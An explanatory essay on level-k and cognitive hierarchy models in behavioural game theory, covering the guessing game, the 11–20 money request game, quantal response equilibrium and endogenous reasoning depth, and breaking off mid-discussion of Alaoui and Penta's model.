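# Level-k reasoning and the difficulty of anticipating more sophisticated opponents

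## The guessing game and the problem of predicting a predictor

Level-k reasoning is an idea from behavioural game theory, the part of economics that studies how real people choose when each person's result depends on what the others choose. Each player has to guess what the others will do, and the others are guessing too. The level-k model sorts people by how many steps of this guessing they carry out. Someone at level 0 gives the others no thought, someone at level 1 responds to people at level 0, someone at level 2 responds to people at level 1, and so on. In laboratory games, most people seem to take one or two steps. That often works well enough against other people, but it is much less clear that it works against an opponent who takes more steps, such as a trained strategist or an AI system.

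Economists usually introduce the subject through the guessing game, also called the p-beauty contest. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used the following rules. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, fractions included, without seeing the others' picks. The organiser multiplies the average of all the numbers by p, a fraction everybody knows in advance, most often 2/3. The player whose number is closest to the result (the target) wins a fixed prize, which is shared if players tie, and the rest get nothing.

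The arithmetic is simple, but the target, two-thirds of the average guess, depends on the players' own guesses. Someone guessing how many beans are in a jar can ignore the other guessers, because their guesses don't change the number of beans. In this game, a player who expects an average of 60 should guess 40. But she has no particular reason to think that only she has reasoned this far, and if the others also guess 40, the target drops to 26.7. She then faces the same problem with a lower number.

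### Keynes's newspaper competition

The British economist John Maynard Keynes described this predicament in the stock market in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), well before anyone had turned it into a game with numbers. He complained that professional investors put most of their effort into predicting what the market will pay for a share in a few months, and little into predicting what the company will earn over its life. But he didn't think they were foolish to do so, because it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share that one believes is worth 30 if one also expects the market to price it at 20 in three months.

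Keynes compared this to newspaper competitions in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Sending in one's own favourites is a poor plan, and so is sending in the faces most people find prettiest, since most people are not sending in their favourites either. A competitor who realises this has reached what Keynes called the third degree, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

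Keynes's contest corresponds to a guessing game with p = 1, in which players try to match the average. As Nagel pointed out, an experimenter can learn little about depth of reasoning from that version. A player who starts from 50 says 50 whether she thinks one step ahead or ten. With p = 2/3, each further step lowers the choice, from 50 to 33.3 to 22.2, so a player's number is some evidence of how many steps ahead she thought.

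The version with numbers came from a puzzle magazine. In 1981 the French *Jeux & Stratégie* held a readers' competition with almost 15,000 entrants, according to a historical account relayed in the blog post *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009), and 4,078 of them tied, so the magazine needed another round to separate them. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, credit Alain Ledoux with the first use of the game, with p = 2/3 and 2,898 players. Hervé Moulin's textbook introduced it to economists in 1986, and Nagel encountered it in a game-theory class whose teacher used it as a demonstration. By then economists had lost track of Ledoux. Bühren, Frank and Nagel (2012), in *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*, describe how he turned up again as one of more than 6,000 chess players in an online run of his game.

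### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what she believes the others will do. In a large group it is simple to find: take the average one expects and multiply by 2/3. In a small group there is a wrinkle, because the player's own number counts towards the average. If the other N − 1 players average m, the number x that lands exactly on the target has to satisfy

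x = p × (x + (N − 1)m) / N, which gives x = p(N − 1)m / (N − p).

With fifteen players, p = 2/3 and the others averaging 50, a player who counts their own guess in the average arrives at 32.6, while the simple rule gives 33.3. With three players, the guess is 28.6. Nagel, whose groups had 15 to 18 members, noted the difference and saw no sign that her students tried to work it out. To win, a player only has to be closer to the target than everyone else.

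A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The guessing game with p below 1 has exactly one, in which everybody says 0. If everyone else says 0 and one player moves to 10, the average rises slightly, but the target stays much nearer to 0 than to 10, and she loses her share of the prize. No other set of choices is an equilibrium. For example, if fifteen players all say 20, the target is 13.3 and they share the prize, but any one of them who moved to 19 would be the closest and take all of it. Nagel's general proof is similar. In any supposed equilibrium where someone chooses a number above 0, the target lies below the highest number chosen, so whoever chose that number could improve her chances by choosing a lower one.

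The equilibrium of 0 is the only forecast of the average that would still be true after every player had read it and acted on it. If a newspaper printed a forecast of 36 before the game and everyone believed it, everyone would say 24, and the average would be 24. If it printed 24, everyone would say 16. In a real game nobody publishes a forecast, so players have to make their own.

### Crossing out numbers

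Players can reason their way to 0 by repeatedly ruling out weakly dominated choices. One choice weakly dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the opponents do, and sometimes better. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. Choosing 66.7 therefore weakly dominates choosing 80 or any other number above 66.7, and a player can rule those numbers out. If all the players do this, the target cannot exceed 44.4, so they can rule out everything above 44.4 too. Repeating this step lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and so on toward 0.

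Each cut after the first rests on an assumption about other people. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, set out what a player has to believe at each stage:

| Highest number left | What a player must believe to go this far |
|---|---|
| 66.7 | Nothing about the others; she only has to avoid weakly dominated choices herself |
| 44.4 | The others are rational and avoid them too |
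| 29.6 | The others also believe that everyone is rational |
| 19.8 | The others also believe that everyone believes this |
| 0 | The same, through infinitely many layers |

Game theorists call the condition in the bottom row common knowledge of rationality. Ten cuts lower the ceiling to 1.7, and no finite number lowers it to 0. Common knowledge of rationality is a strong assumption to make about a room full of strangers. A player may be sure that she would never guess 80 and fairly sure that the others would not, but have no opinion on whether they think that she thinks that they would not.

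The details of the rules affect which equilibria exist. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the newspaper's lawyer insisted on whole numbers, arguing that decimals would make it a game of pure luck and therefore an illegal gamble. Nagel and colleagues note that with whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing 0. If everyone chooses 1, the target is 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0, and in a large group one person switching to 0 barely moves it.

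Seel and Tsakas raise a more serious objection to the way people usually teach the argument. A rational player can choose a number above 66.7, although people often say otherwise. Suppose a player is convinced that everybody else will say 99.5. If she says 99, the target is about 66.3, and she takes the whole prize because she is the closest. Her belief is peculiar, but 99 is a best response to it, since no other number could earn her more. The only advantage of 66.7 over 99 is that it wins whenever 99 would and in many other cases too.

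The descent is far slower if players rule out only strictly dominated choices, those for which some alternative does better whatever the opponents do. Seel and Tsakas prove that in the whole-number game each round eliminates at most one number, always the highest one left, so getting from 100 down to 1 takes 99 rounds, each requiring a further layer of belief about the other players. When fractions are allowed, only 100 is ever eliminated. The quick descent through 66.7 and 44.4 therefore depends on players also giving up choices that are never better than some alternative but not always worse, which is a sensible habit rather than a requirement of rationality.

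### Two players and many

With only two players, the best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. The average of two numbers is halfway between them, so two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, and the lower number wins. If one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 90, the target is 30, so the first misses by 30 and the second by 60. Nobody can go below 0, so a player who chooses it can at worst tie with an opponent who also chose it. That makes 0 a weakly dominant strategy, a choice that is never worse than any other and sometimes better. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, stress that a rational player can find it without assuming anything about her opponent, although only 13 of 132 people in their sessions chose 0 in the first round.

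This protection disappears when a third player joins. If the three numbers are 0, 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who chose 30 wins. In a game between 0 and 30 alone, 0 would have won, but the 60 raises the target above 15, the midpoint between them. With three or more players, the best number depends on what the others will choose, and even a player who knows the theory perfectly does not know that.

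If the numbers chosen by a large group average 36, the target is 24. A player who followed the elimination to its end and chose 0 misses by 24 and loses to everyone who chose a number between 0 and 48, including people who thought for only ten seconds. Her logic was sound, but she wrongly assumed that the rest of the group had followed it too. Someone who foresaw the target of 24, assumed the others had as well, and so chose 16 would also lose to a player who chose 24. The best position in this game is one step ahead of the average player, and a player three steps ahead does about as badly as one who is behind.

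An average of 36 is realistic. Nagel's students averaged 36.73 in their first round with p = 2/3, which puts the target at about 24.5. Readers who entered the *Financial Times* contest averaged 18.91, and the winning number was 13. The two groups played by nearly the same rules, with 0 as an equilibrium in both, but the right answers were more than eleven points apart. To know which answer to give, a player needed to know something about the people in the group.

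Grosskopf and Nagel distinguish a player's doubt that the others are rational from her belief that the others doubt one another. A group in which everyone can find the equilibrium may still choose numbers well above 0 if each player suspects that the others are less confident than she is in the group's rationality. Their choices look much like those of people who never saw the equilibrium, and researchers have found it surprisingly hard to tell the two groups apart.

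If a player with a good model of how such groups think joins the group whose average guess is 36, she guesses 24 and wins the prize. The others have no comparable model of her, but in a large group they hardly need one, because her guess barely changes the average. With only two or three players, or when the stakes are a contract or a piece of territory, her choices are a large part of what the others have to predict. How do people form beliefs about others' reasoning, and how well do they do when the person they are trying to predict reasons better than they do?

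## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, and the experiments behind them

In the level-k model, each player acts as if everyone else reasons one step less than she does. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the model in 1994 and 1995 using small games presented as payoff tables, and Nagel applied it to the guessing game.

In a level-k model, level 0 players usually choose at random, with every option equally likely. A player at any higher level k makes the best response to the belief that everybody else is at level k − 1. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, level 0 players average 50, so a level 1 player, who expects that average, chooses 33.3. A level 2 player expects everyone else to choose 33.3 and chooses 22.2, and a level 3 player chooses 14.8. In general, a level k player chooses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k increases but never reaches it.

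Players at level 1 and above are rational in the economist's sense, because they understand the rules, want to win, and choose the best number given what they expect others to choose. But their expectations are wrong, because a level 2 player, for example, doesn't consider that anyone else might also be at level 2 or higher. The error gets worse as the level rises. A level 10 player chooses 0.9 because she expects everybody else to choose 1.3.

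### The cognitive hierarchy model

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave the players a more sensible belief. In their version, a player at level k still thinks that nobody reasons as far as she does, but she expects a mixture of all the lower levels, and she has their relative proportions right. To compute her choice one needs to know how many people are at each level. Camerer and colleagues proposed the Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

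f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model has a single parameter, τ (tau), which is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. The share of level-k players is τ/k times the share of level-(k−1) players, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer, Ho and Chong found this plausible because a player who takes one more step has to do all the earlier computations and then combine the results, which strains working memory.

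Suppose τ is 1.5. Then 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% are at level 1. A level 2 player believes that everyone else is in one of these two groups, so she scales their shares up to 40% and 60%. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 26.7. A level 3 player expects 28% of the others to be at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2. She therefore expects an average of 35.9 and chooses 23.9.

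| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy model | Choice in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 10 | almost nobody | 22.3 | 0.9 |

The numbers in the last column keep falling, while those in the cognitive hierarchy column settle at 22.3. This is two-thirds of 33.5, the average guess of the whole population, so a level 10 player in the cognitive hierarchy model is practically certain to win. She ignores players at her own level and above, but there are too few of them for this to hurt her. In the level-k model, the same player ignores everyone below level 9 as well.

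In both models, no player expects to meet an opponent who reasons at their own level. Camerer and colleagues built this in as an assumption. They defended it with psychological evidence that people overrate their relative skill, and with the remark that the brain doesn't always understand its own limits. They also tried a variant in which players do allow for others at their own level. It was harder to solve, because beliefs and choices within each level then have to agree, and it fitted the five data sets they tried less well. The better fit of the original model is only indirect evidence about what players actually believe.

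A market-entry game separates the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models more sharply than the guessing game does. Many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction d of them. Staying out pays 0.5. Entering pays 1 if there is room and nothing if too many firms enter. In experiments, the share of players who enter rises smoothly with d and stays close to it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own pilot experiments that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". The players can't talk to each other, so they can't agree on who will enter.

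In the level-k model, a level 1 player expects half the others to enter, so she enters whenever d is above 0.5. A level 2 player expects everyone to act like level 1, so she does the opposite, and level 3 does the opposite of level 2. With the population shares in the table, total entry is about 41% for every d below one half and about 59% for every d above it. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts entry much better. If the market has room for 30% of the firms, a level 2 player expects only half of the level 0 players to enter, which is 20% of her opponents, so she enters. A level 3 player expects the level 2 players to fill the market, so she stays out. Total entry is about 36%. With room for 70%, it is about 64%. Real players make the same errors, entering slightly too often when the market is small and slightly too rarely when it is large.

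The cognitive hierarchy model predicts behavior badly in the guessing game for two. The lower number always wins there, so everyone at level 1 or above should choose 0. At τ = 1.5 that is 78% of players, but only 10% chose 0 in Grosskopf and Nagel's sessions. The level-k model has the same problem, since its level 1 player should also choose 0. When Camerer and colleagues ran the two-player game, 24 students at Pasadena City College averaged 54.2, while 24 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) averaged 21.7 and chose 0 more often than any other number. Many people apparently reason about one opponent as they would about a large group. This suggests that players who calculate "50 times two-thirds" often do so out of habit, without working out a best response.

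### First guesses in the laboratory and the newspapers

Nagel ran ten sessions of four rounds each, with the players seated far apart in a large classroom. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The fraction p was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. She varied p to find out where people start their reasoning. Players who eliminate dominated choices start from 100, the top of the scale, so with p = 2/3 their guesses should fall at 66.7, 44.4 or 29.6. Those who start from a random or typical player begin at 50 and should guess 33.3 or 22.2.

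Nagel drew a band around each predicted number to classify the guesses. With p = 2/3 the bands ran from 30 to 37 for one step, from 20 to 25 for two and from 13 to 16 for three. With both p = 2/3 and p = 1/2, nearly half of first-round guesses fell in the bands for one or two steps, and few fell between them. Only 6 to 10% were at three steps or more, and nobody in these sessions chose 0. The sessions with p = 4/3 are the most informative, because a player there cannot eliminate any numbers. Starting at 50 and multiplying by 4/3 gives numbers above 50, and most people chose numbers in that range, with an average guess of 60.1.

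Reasoning two steps was also close to optimal. With p = 1/2, the target was about 13.5, and two steps of reasoning lead to a guess of 12.5. Almost 30% of the guesses were in the band around 12.5.

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) repeated the exercise with groups of three and seven, and in some of their games the players chose between 100 and 200, which makes the elimination finite. With p = 1.3 the target cannot be lower than 130, so nobody should choose less than that. If everyone sees this, the target cannot be lower than 169, and a third step leads to 200. With this p, the 71 players in the first-round data that Camerer and colleagues list averaged exactly 150, the midpoint of the scale. With p = 1.1 the average was 152. When the range was 0 to 100 and p was 0.7, it was 38.9. People in these experiments moved a step or two down from 50 but hardly moved up from 150, and neither model explains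 why the direction should matter.

Students in laboratory experiments have a few minutes to choose and play for a small prize. To study how people choose when they have a week or more, Nagel and colleagues compared the *Financial Times* contest with two others. The Spanish business daily *Expansión* received 3,696 entries for a prize of 100,000 pesetas (about $800), and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* received about 2,700 for a prize of 1,000 marks. *Spektrum* presented the rules as a fairy tale about a country where the most beautiful person is the one whose hair is two-thirds of the average length.

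The Spanish entries averaged 25.5, the German ones 22.1 and the London ones 18.9. In all three contests the guesses clustered around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium. The cluster at the equilibrium was missing from the student sessions, and apart from newspaper readers it was prominent only among game theorists. Many entrants sent in comments on their reasoning, and Nagel and colleagues found none who had stopped after exactly four steps. People took one, two or occasionally three steps, or reasoned all the way to the equilibrium.

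Experimenters have little control over a contest run in a newspaper. Some *Expansión* readers sent several entries, about 1% of the total, and some entrants colluded. The *Financial Times* printed a worked example in which the winning number was 20, and its readers chose numbers above 50 much less often than other newspapers' readers, so the example may partly explain the low London average. Choices still clustered at 33 and 22 in every contest, and the rules give no reason to favour those two numbers apart from the reasoning that starts at 50.

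Camerer and colleagues collected 24 sets of guessing-game data and estimated τ for each. These are some of the groups that played with an equilibrium of 0:

| Group | Players | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech's board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
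| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Across all 24 sets, the mean τ is 1.61 and the median is 1.30. Chief executives' guesses were similar to those of eighty-year-olds. The last column is not a ranking of intelligence, because a game theorist who expects to play other game theorists has good reason to choose a low number, whatever her ability.

### One number, several explanations

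A guess of 22 is the level 2 choice, but a player can also reach it by different reasoning. Suppose she rules out everything above 66.7, because no sensible person would choose it, and assumes that the others spread their guesses evenly over what is left. She expects an average of 33.3 and chooses 22.2, without imagining that the others respond to anyone's expected guess. The two rules also give the same guess at every further step, so guesses in the standard game cannot distinguish them, however many are collected.

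Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed their experiment around this problem. Each player in their games has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a personal target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. She earns more the closer she comes to her target times her partner's guess. Imagine a player with limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 0.7, whose partner has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 1.3:

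- At level 1 she expects her partner to guess 600, the middle of his range, and chooses 0.7 × 600 = 420.
- At level 2 she expects a level 1 partner, who expects 300 from her and guesses 390. She chooses 273.
- At level 3 she expects her partner to respond to her 420 with 546, and chooses 382.
- In equilibrium her partner guesses 300, his lower limit, and she chooses 210.

These numbers are far apart and in no particular order, so a player whose choices keep matching one rule's predictions is probably following that rule. The 88 subjects, all at the University of California, San Diego, played 16 such games, with a new partner each time and no feedback on their results. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole numbers, yet 43 subjects came within half a point of the same rule's prediction in at least seven games. Of these, twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and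 eight played the equilibrium.

The other 45 were harder to classify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated which rule came closest for each subject. As a check that earlier studies lacked, they built 88 artificial rules, each copied from one subject's guesses, and tested whether any of them explained another subject better than the original rules did. They also used records of what each subject had looked up, since the computer showed the limits and targets only on request. They could classify 55 subjects with some confidence: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten at equilibrium, and one who seemed to respond to what the other subjects were really doing. They found almost no evidence of players who eliminate choices in the other way.

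This is the strongest evidence for the level-k model among these experiments. A person who is confused, spiteful or afraid of risk does not choose 420 and then the matching number in the next six games. She must have understood the game and calculated correctly from too simple a belief about her partner. But 33 of the 88 subjects fit no rule reliably and eleven fit a rule other than level-k, so the model describes only half of them.

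### The 11–20 money request game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, instead looked for a game so simple that hardly anyone would use anything other than level-k reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, which is also the natural choice for someone who prefers not to think about the opponent, so 20 is the level-0 choice. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39. The best response to 19 is 18, and the best response to 18 is 17, so level-1 players ask for 19, level-2 players for 18 and level-3 players for 17. Finding each best response only requires subtracting one. Players also don't need to be certain about the opponent. A player who thinks there is more than a 52.5% chance that the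 other will ask for 19 should still ask for 18. Undercutting doesn't reduce the opponent's payoff, so concern for the opponent shouldn't deter a player from doing it.

If a player were certain to make one particular request, the other would undercut it, so in equilibrium both players choose at random from 15 to 20, with probabilities that make each of these requests earn 20 shekels on average. The table compares these probabilities with the requests of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not yet studied game theory. The last column shows what each request would have earned, on average, against these students.

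| Request | Level | Students who chose it | Equilibrium | Average earnings against these students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the students to explain their choices. Almost everyone who had asked for these amounts described the step-by-step reasoning. Those who asked for less were often guessing, and only one student explained a request of 16 as a fourth step. So even in a game that encourages repeated subtraction, the students stopped by the third step. Stopping at three steps worked well in this group, because 17 earned the most.

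Arad and Rubinstein tested two possible reasons for stopping. The first was that the starting point was not obvious enough. In a second version of the game, a player who asked for 20 could also win the bonus if the other player asked for 11, which made 20 more attractive. The share of students asking for 20 rose to 13%, and the rest took fewer steps than before, with 47% at 19 and only 10% at 17. The second possible reason was that each step was too expensive, since a request of 16 gives up four certain shekels. In a third version, every choice below 20 paid the same 17 shekels plus the possible bonus, so further steps cost nothing. Students still did not take more steps, with 40% choosing 19, 21% choosing 18 and 9% choosing 17.

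The students' explanations also bear on the choice between the two models. In the cognitive hierarchy model a player weighs up several kinds of opponent at once, and Arad and Rubinstein found no sign of this in what the students wrote. They were cautious about this evidence, since someone who writes "most people will say 19" may well have thought of the few who would say 20 without mentioning them.

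### What changes when people play again

Players learn quickly in the guessing game. In one of Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, the median guess fell from 33 to 20, then 12.5, then 8. With p = 1/2, more than half the guesses in the fourth round were below 1, although only three of the 48 players chose exactly 0. With p = 4/3, players moved towards the equilibrium of 100, and the share who chose it rose from 16% in the second round to 68% in the fourth. Some of those who chose other numbers wrote that a share of the split prize was too small to make the obvious answer worth giving.

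Nagel found that people did not reason more deeply as they gained experience. She measured each guess from the average of the previous round, which everyone could see on the blackboard. If that average was 27, one step leads to 18 and two steps lead to 12. Two steps remained the most common depth, and in the later rounds with p = 2/3 it accounted for nearly half the guesses. Guesses moved closer to 0 because the average they started from kept dropping. After the first round, the guesses also no longer formed neat clusters, so the term "levels" fits the later rounds less well.

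Her own explanation was simpler and didn't require players to reason about what others were thinking. Players see whether they went too low or too high compared with the target, and adjust accordingly next time. On average, 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

Players get no such help in the 11–20 game, because its equilibrium is a set of odds rather than a single number that a group could drift towards. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter had people play it repeatedly and found at best a little learning. Time pressure moved choices closer to the equilibrium, but they suspect that this was a coincidence, and that hurried people follow their intuition and feel less drawn to the high, profitable numbers.

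### Level 0 and the shares of each level

Every choice in the level-k model depends on how level 0 players are assumed to behave, but hardly anyone is at level 0. Level 0 is mostly what level 1 players believe about their opponents. The modeller cannot observe this belief and has to assume it. In the guessing game the assumption is fairly harmless, because a random choice averages 50, which is an obvious number anyway. In other games there may be no obvious starting point, or each player may have her own.

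Arad and Rubinstein give the example of a hide-and-seek game, in which one player hides something in one of several places and the other guesses where. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a level-k model to the results in 2007 and found many players at levels 3 and 4. Stefan Penczynski later analysed the arguments that players gave in the same game. The players did not share a starting point, and only a few reasoned more than two steps from their own, so the high levels in the 2007 estimates probably came from the model's assumption about level 0.

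The other complaint concerns the shares of players at each level. In a typical study the researcher assumes a level 0, assumes that everyone else is at some level but sometimes errs at random, and finds the mixture of levels that best fits the results. This always produces an answer, and it assigns a level even to the players who used a completely different rule. Because researchers estimate the shares, the model's main ingredient, anew for each data set, the model does not predict the results.

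Camerer and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested using τ = 1.5 everywhere. Their separate estimates of τ for 60 games of other kinds were fairly consistent, with a median of 1.55 and half the values between 0.98 and 2.21. But a forecaster who used 1.5 for the guessing game would predict an average of 33.5, which is nine points too low for Caltech's board and fourteen too high for the game theorists. In *Cognitive Hierarchies in the Minimizer Game*, Berger, De Silva and Fellner-Röhling (2015) designed a new game to test the fixed value without adjusting any parameters.

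In some games, also, no value of τ fits well. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, many people chose the equilibrium option, although no number of steps leads there from a random level 0. The best-fitting τ was 0, which treats everyone as choosing at random. Camerer and colleagues point out that the fit improves if some level 0 players choose the equilibrium option, but then the modeller is again choosing level 0 to suit the data.

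### Players who make mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different explanation in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, people have correct beliefs about how others play, but they don't always pick the best option. They make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability that a player chooses option a is

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / (sum of e^(λu(b)) over all options b)

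where u(a) is what option a earns on average against the others' actual play, mistakes included. The parameter λ measures how carefully people choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Ann and Ben each call heads or tails. Ann wins $4 if both call heads and $1 if both call tails, while Ben wins $1 if the calls differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Ben calls heads one time in five, which makes Ann indifferent, and Ann calls heads half the time, which makes Ben indifferent. Oddly, the size of Ann's prize for two heads has no effect on how often she calls heads. In a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, Ann calls heads 72% of the time and Ben 39%. Ben responds to Ann's preference for heads by calling heads less than half the time, but still often enough that heads remains her better choice. Most people would expect something like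 this from real players.

Quantal response equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model relax different assumptions of the standard theory. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people respond perfectly to wrong expectations about how others will play. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people's expectations are correct but their responses are imperfect, so they cannot underestimate their opponents in this model.

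The theory of mistakes fits the guessing game poorly. Mistakes should spread the guesses smoothly, with more near the profitable numbers, but the actual guesses cluster at 33 and 22. Costa-Gomes and Crawford compare these clusters to the lines in a chemical spectrum, which point to separate elements. The theory doesn't fit the 11–20 results either. Against the Tel Aviv students, a request of 16 earned 22.4 shekels on average and a request of 18 earned 20.4. Players with correct beliefs and occasional lapses should have chosen 16 more often than 18, whatever the value of λ, but five times as many chose 18. A strong dislike of risk could explain part of this, because 18 guarantees two more shekels than 16, but the simpler explanation is that 18 takes two steps of reasoning and 16 takes four.

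Errors still matter. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, combines errors and limited reasoning in one model. Its players differ in how carefully they choose, and they may underestimate how carefully others choose. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case. Experiments designed to distinguish between the explanations gave clear evidence that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, but evidence that people underestimate others' care appeared in only some of the games.

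### Forecasts from machine learning

Most of these comparisons rest on a few dozen games, which economists designed to make a point. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2025) used a computer to generate more than 2,400 two-player games, each a small table of payoffs, and collected over 90,000 decisions from people seeing the games for the first time. They then trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with no built-in theory of how people reason, to predict the choices.

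The network predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural theories did. The choices therefore contain regularities that levels of reasoning and random mistakes don't explain, at least in the usual models, which use the same settings for every game. Because the network's predictions come without an explanation, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt it around two quantities familiar to behavioural economists: how reliably people choose the better option given what they expect, and how far they think about the other player. When the payoff table was more complicated, people chose the better option less reliably and reasoned less about their opponent.

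## Whether people underestimate others or reach their own limit

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that people underestimate one another. A player who takes two steps acts as if the others take only one, and many of the others take two or three. The conclusion rests on four claims:

1. In games where players must guess what the others will do, most people's choices match one or two steps of reasoning.
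2. Those choices are best responses to what the players believe about the others.
3. The players believe that the others reason less far than they do.
4. The others in fact reason further than that.

If all four claims are true, people regularly underestimate their opponents, and they would presumably also underestimate an opponent who reasons much further than any student in a laboratory. But the experiments described so far mostly support the first claim. The third is an assumption of the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, so a researcher who classifies a player as level 2 has already assumed that the player expects the others to reason less than she does. If the player believed something else and chose the same number, the researcher would classify her in the same way.

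In the 11–20 game, 32% of the Tel Aviv students asked for 17 shekels, which counts as level 3 and supposedly reflects a belief that the opponent is at level 2 and will ask for 18. Now imagine a student who knows what everyone in her group will ask for. Since 30% will ask for 18, a request of 17 earns 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, more than any other request. So she asks for 17 too, although she knows that 39% of the group will ask for 17, 16 or 15, which count as level 3 or higher. A student who thinks nobody else got beyond 18 would make the same choice.

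### Observed level and cognitive bound

A player's "level" can mean either her observed level, which is the number of steps of reasoning her choice corresponds to, or her cognitive bound, which is the largest number of steps she can carry out in that game. The observed level cannot exceed the bound, because nobody can act on a step she hasn't thought of, but it can be lower. A player who understands five steps will take only three if she expects her opponent to take two. Her choice therefore gives only a minimum for the depth she is capable of, as Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) point out in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*.

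Suppose Carla and Daniel both ask for 18 in the 11–20 game. Carla has followed the undercutting all the way down, but she expects her opponent to ask for 19. She may be underestimating her opponent. Daniel thought of 19, then of 18, and got no further. He may well think his opponent is cleverer than he is, but he can't work out what a cleverer person would do. If someone told them both that the opponent was an expert, Carla would ask for less and Daniel would still ask for 18.

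The claim that people underestimate others requires that most players could reason further but stop because they expect their opponents to reason less. If most players stop because they have reached their own limit, the experiments have measured how far people can think and provide little evidence about what people think of each other.

### What another step is worth

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model that distinguishes players who underestimate others from players who reach their own limit. Depth is endogenous because the model determines how far a player thinks, instead of assigning her a level in advance.

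A player starts from an obvious choice, such as 20 in the 11–20 game, and considers one further step at a time. Step number k has a cost c(k), which depends on her ability, and a value v(k), which depends only on the payoffs in the game. She takes the step if its value is at least as high as its cost. Her cognitive bound is the first point at which she stops:

bound = the smallest k for which c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

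For example, suppose that every step is worth 10 to her and that the steps cost 2, 6, 12, 1, 1, 1 and so on. She stops after two steps, because the third costs more than it is worth. If she could see all the costs in advance, she would take the third step, because she would then notice the pattern and each later step would cost only 1. But she can't know this until she has taken it. Alaoui and Penta consider this short-sightedness realistic, because people don't know what they haven't thought about yet. If the value of each step rises to 12, she takes the third step and continues without limit. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they did this calculation, not that anyone actually does it.

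Higher stakes make further reasoning more valuable without making it harder, provided that the game is otherwise the same. In Alaoui and Penta's version of the 11–20 game, the bonus for asking for exactly one token less than the opponent is either 20 or 80 tokens. Each step of reasoning is equally hard in both cases, so the model predicts that people take at least as many steps when the bonus is 80 as when it is 20.

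How far she thinks is only half of the model, because her choice also depends on her opponent. From what she knows of his ability and his payoffs, she forms a view of where he would stop, say after m steps. But she can only picture him taking steps that she has thought of herself. If her own bound is b, the deepest opponent she can picture takes b − 1 steps. She then takes one step more than the opponent she pictures, so

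observed level = the smaller of b and m + 1

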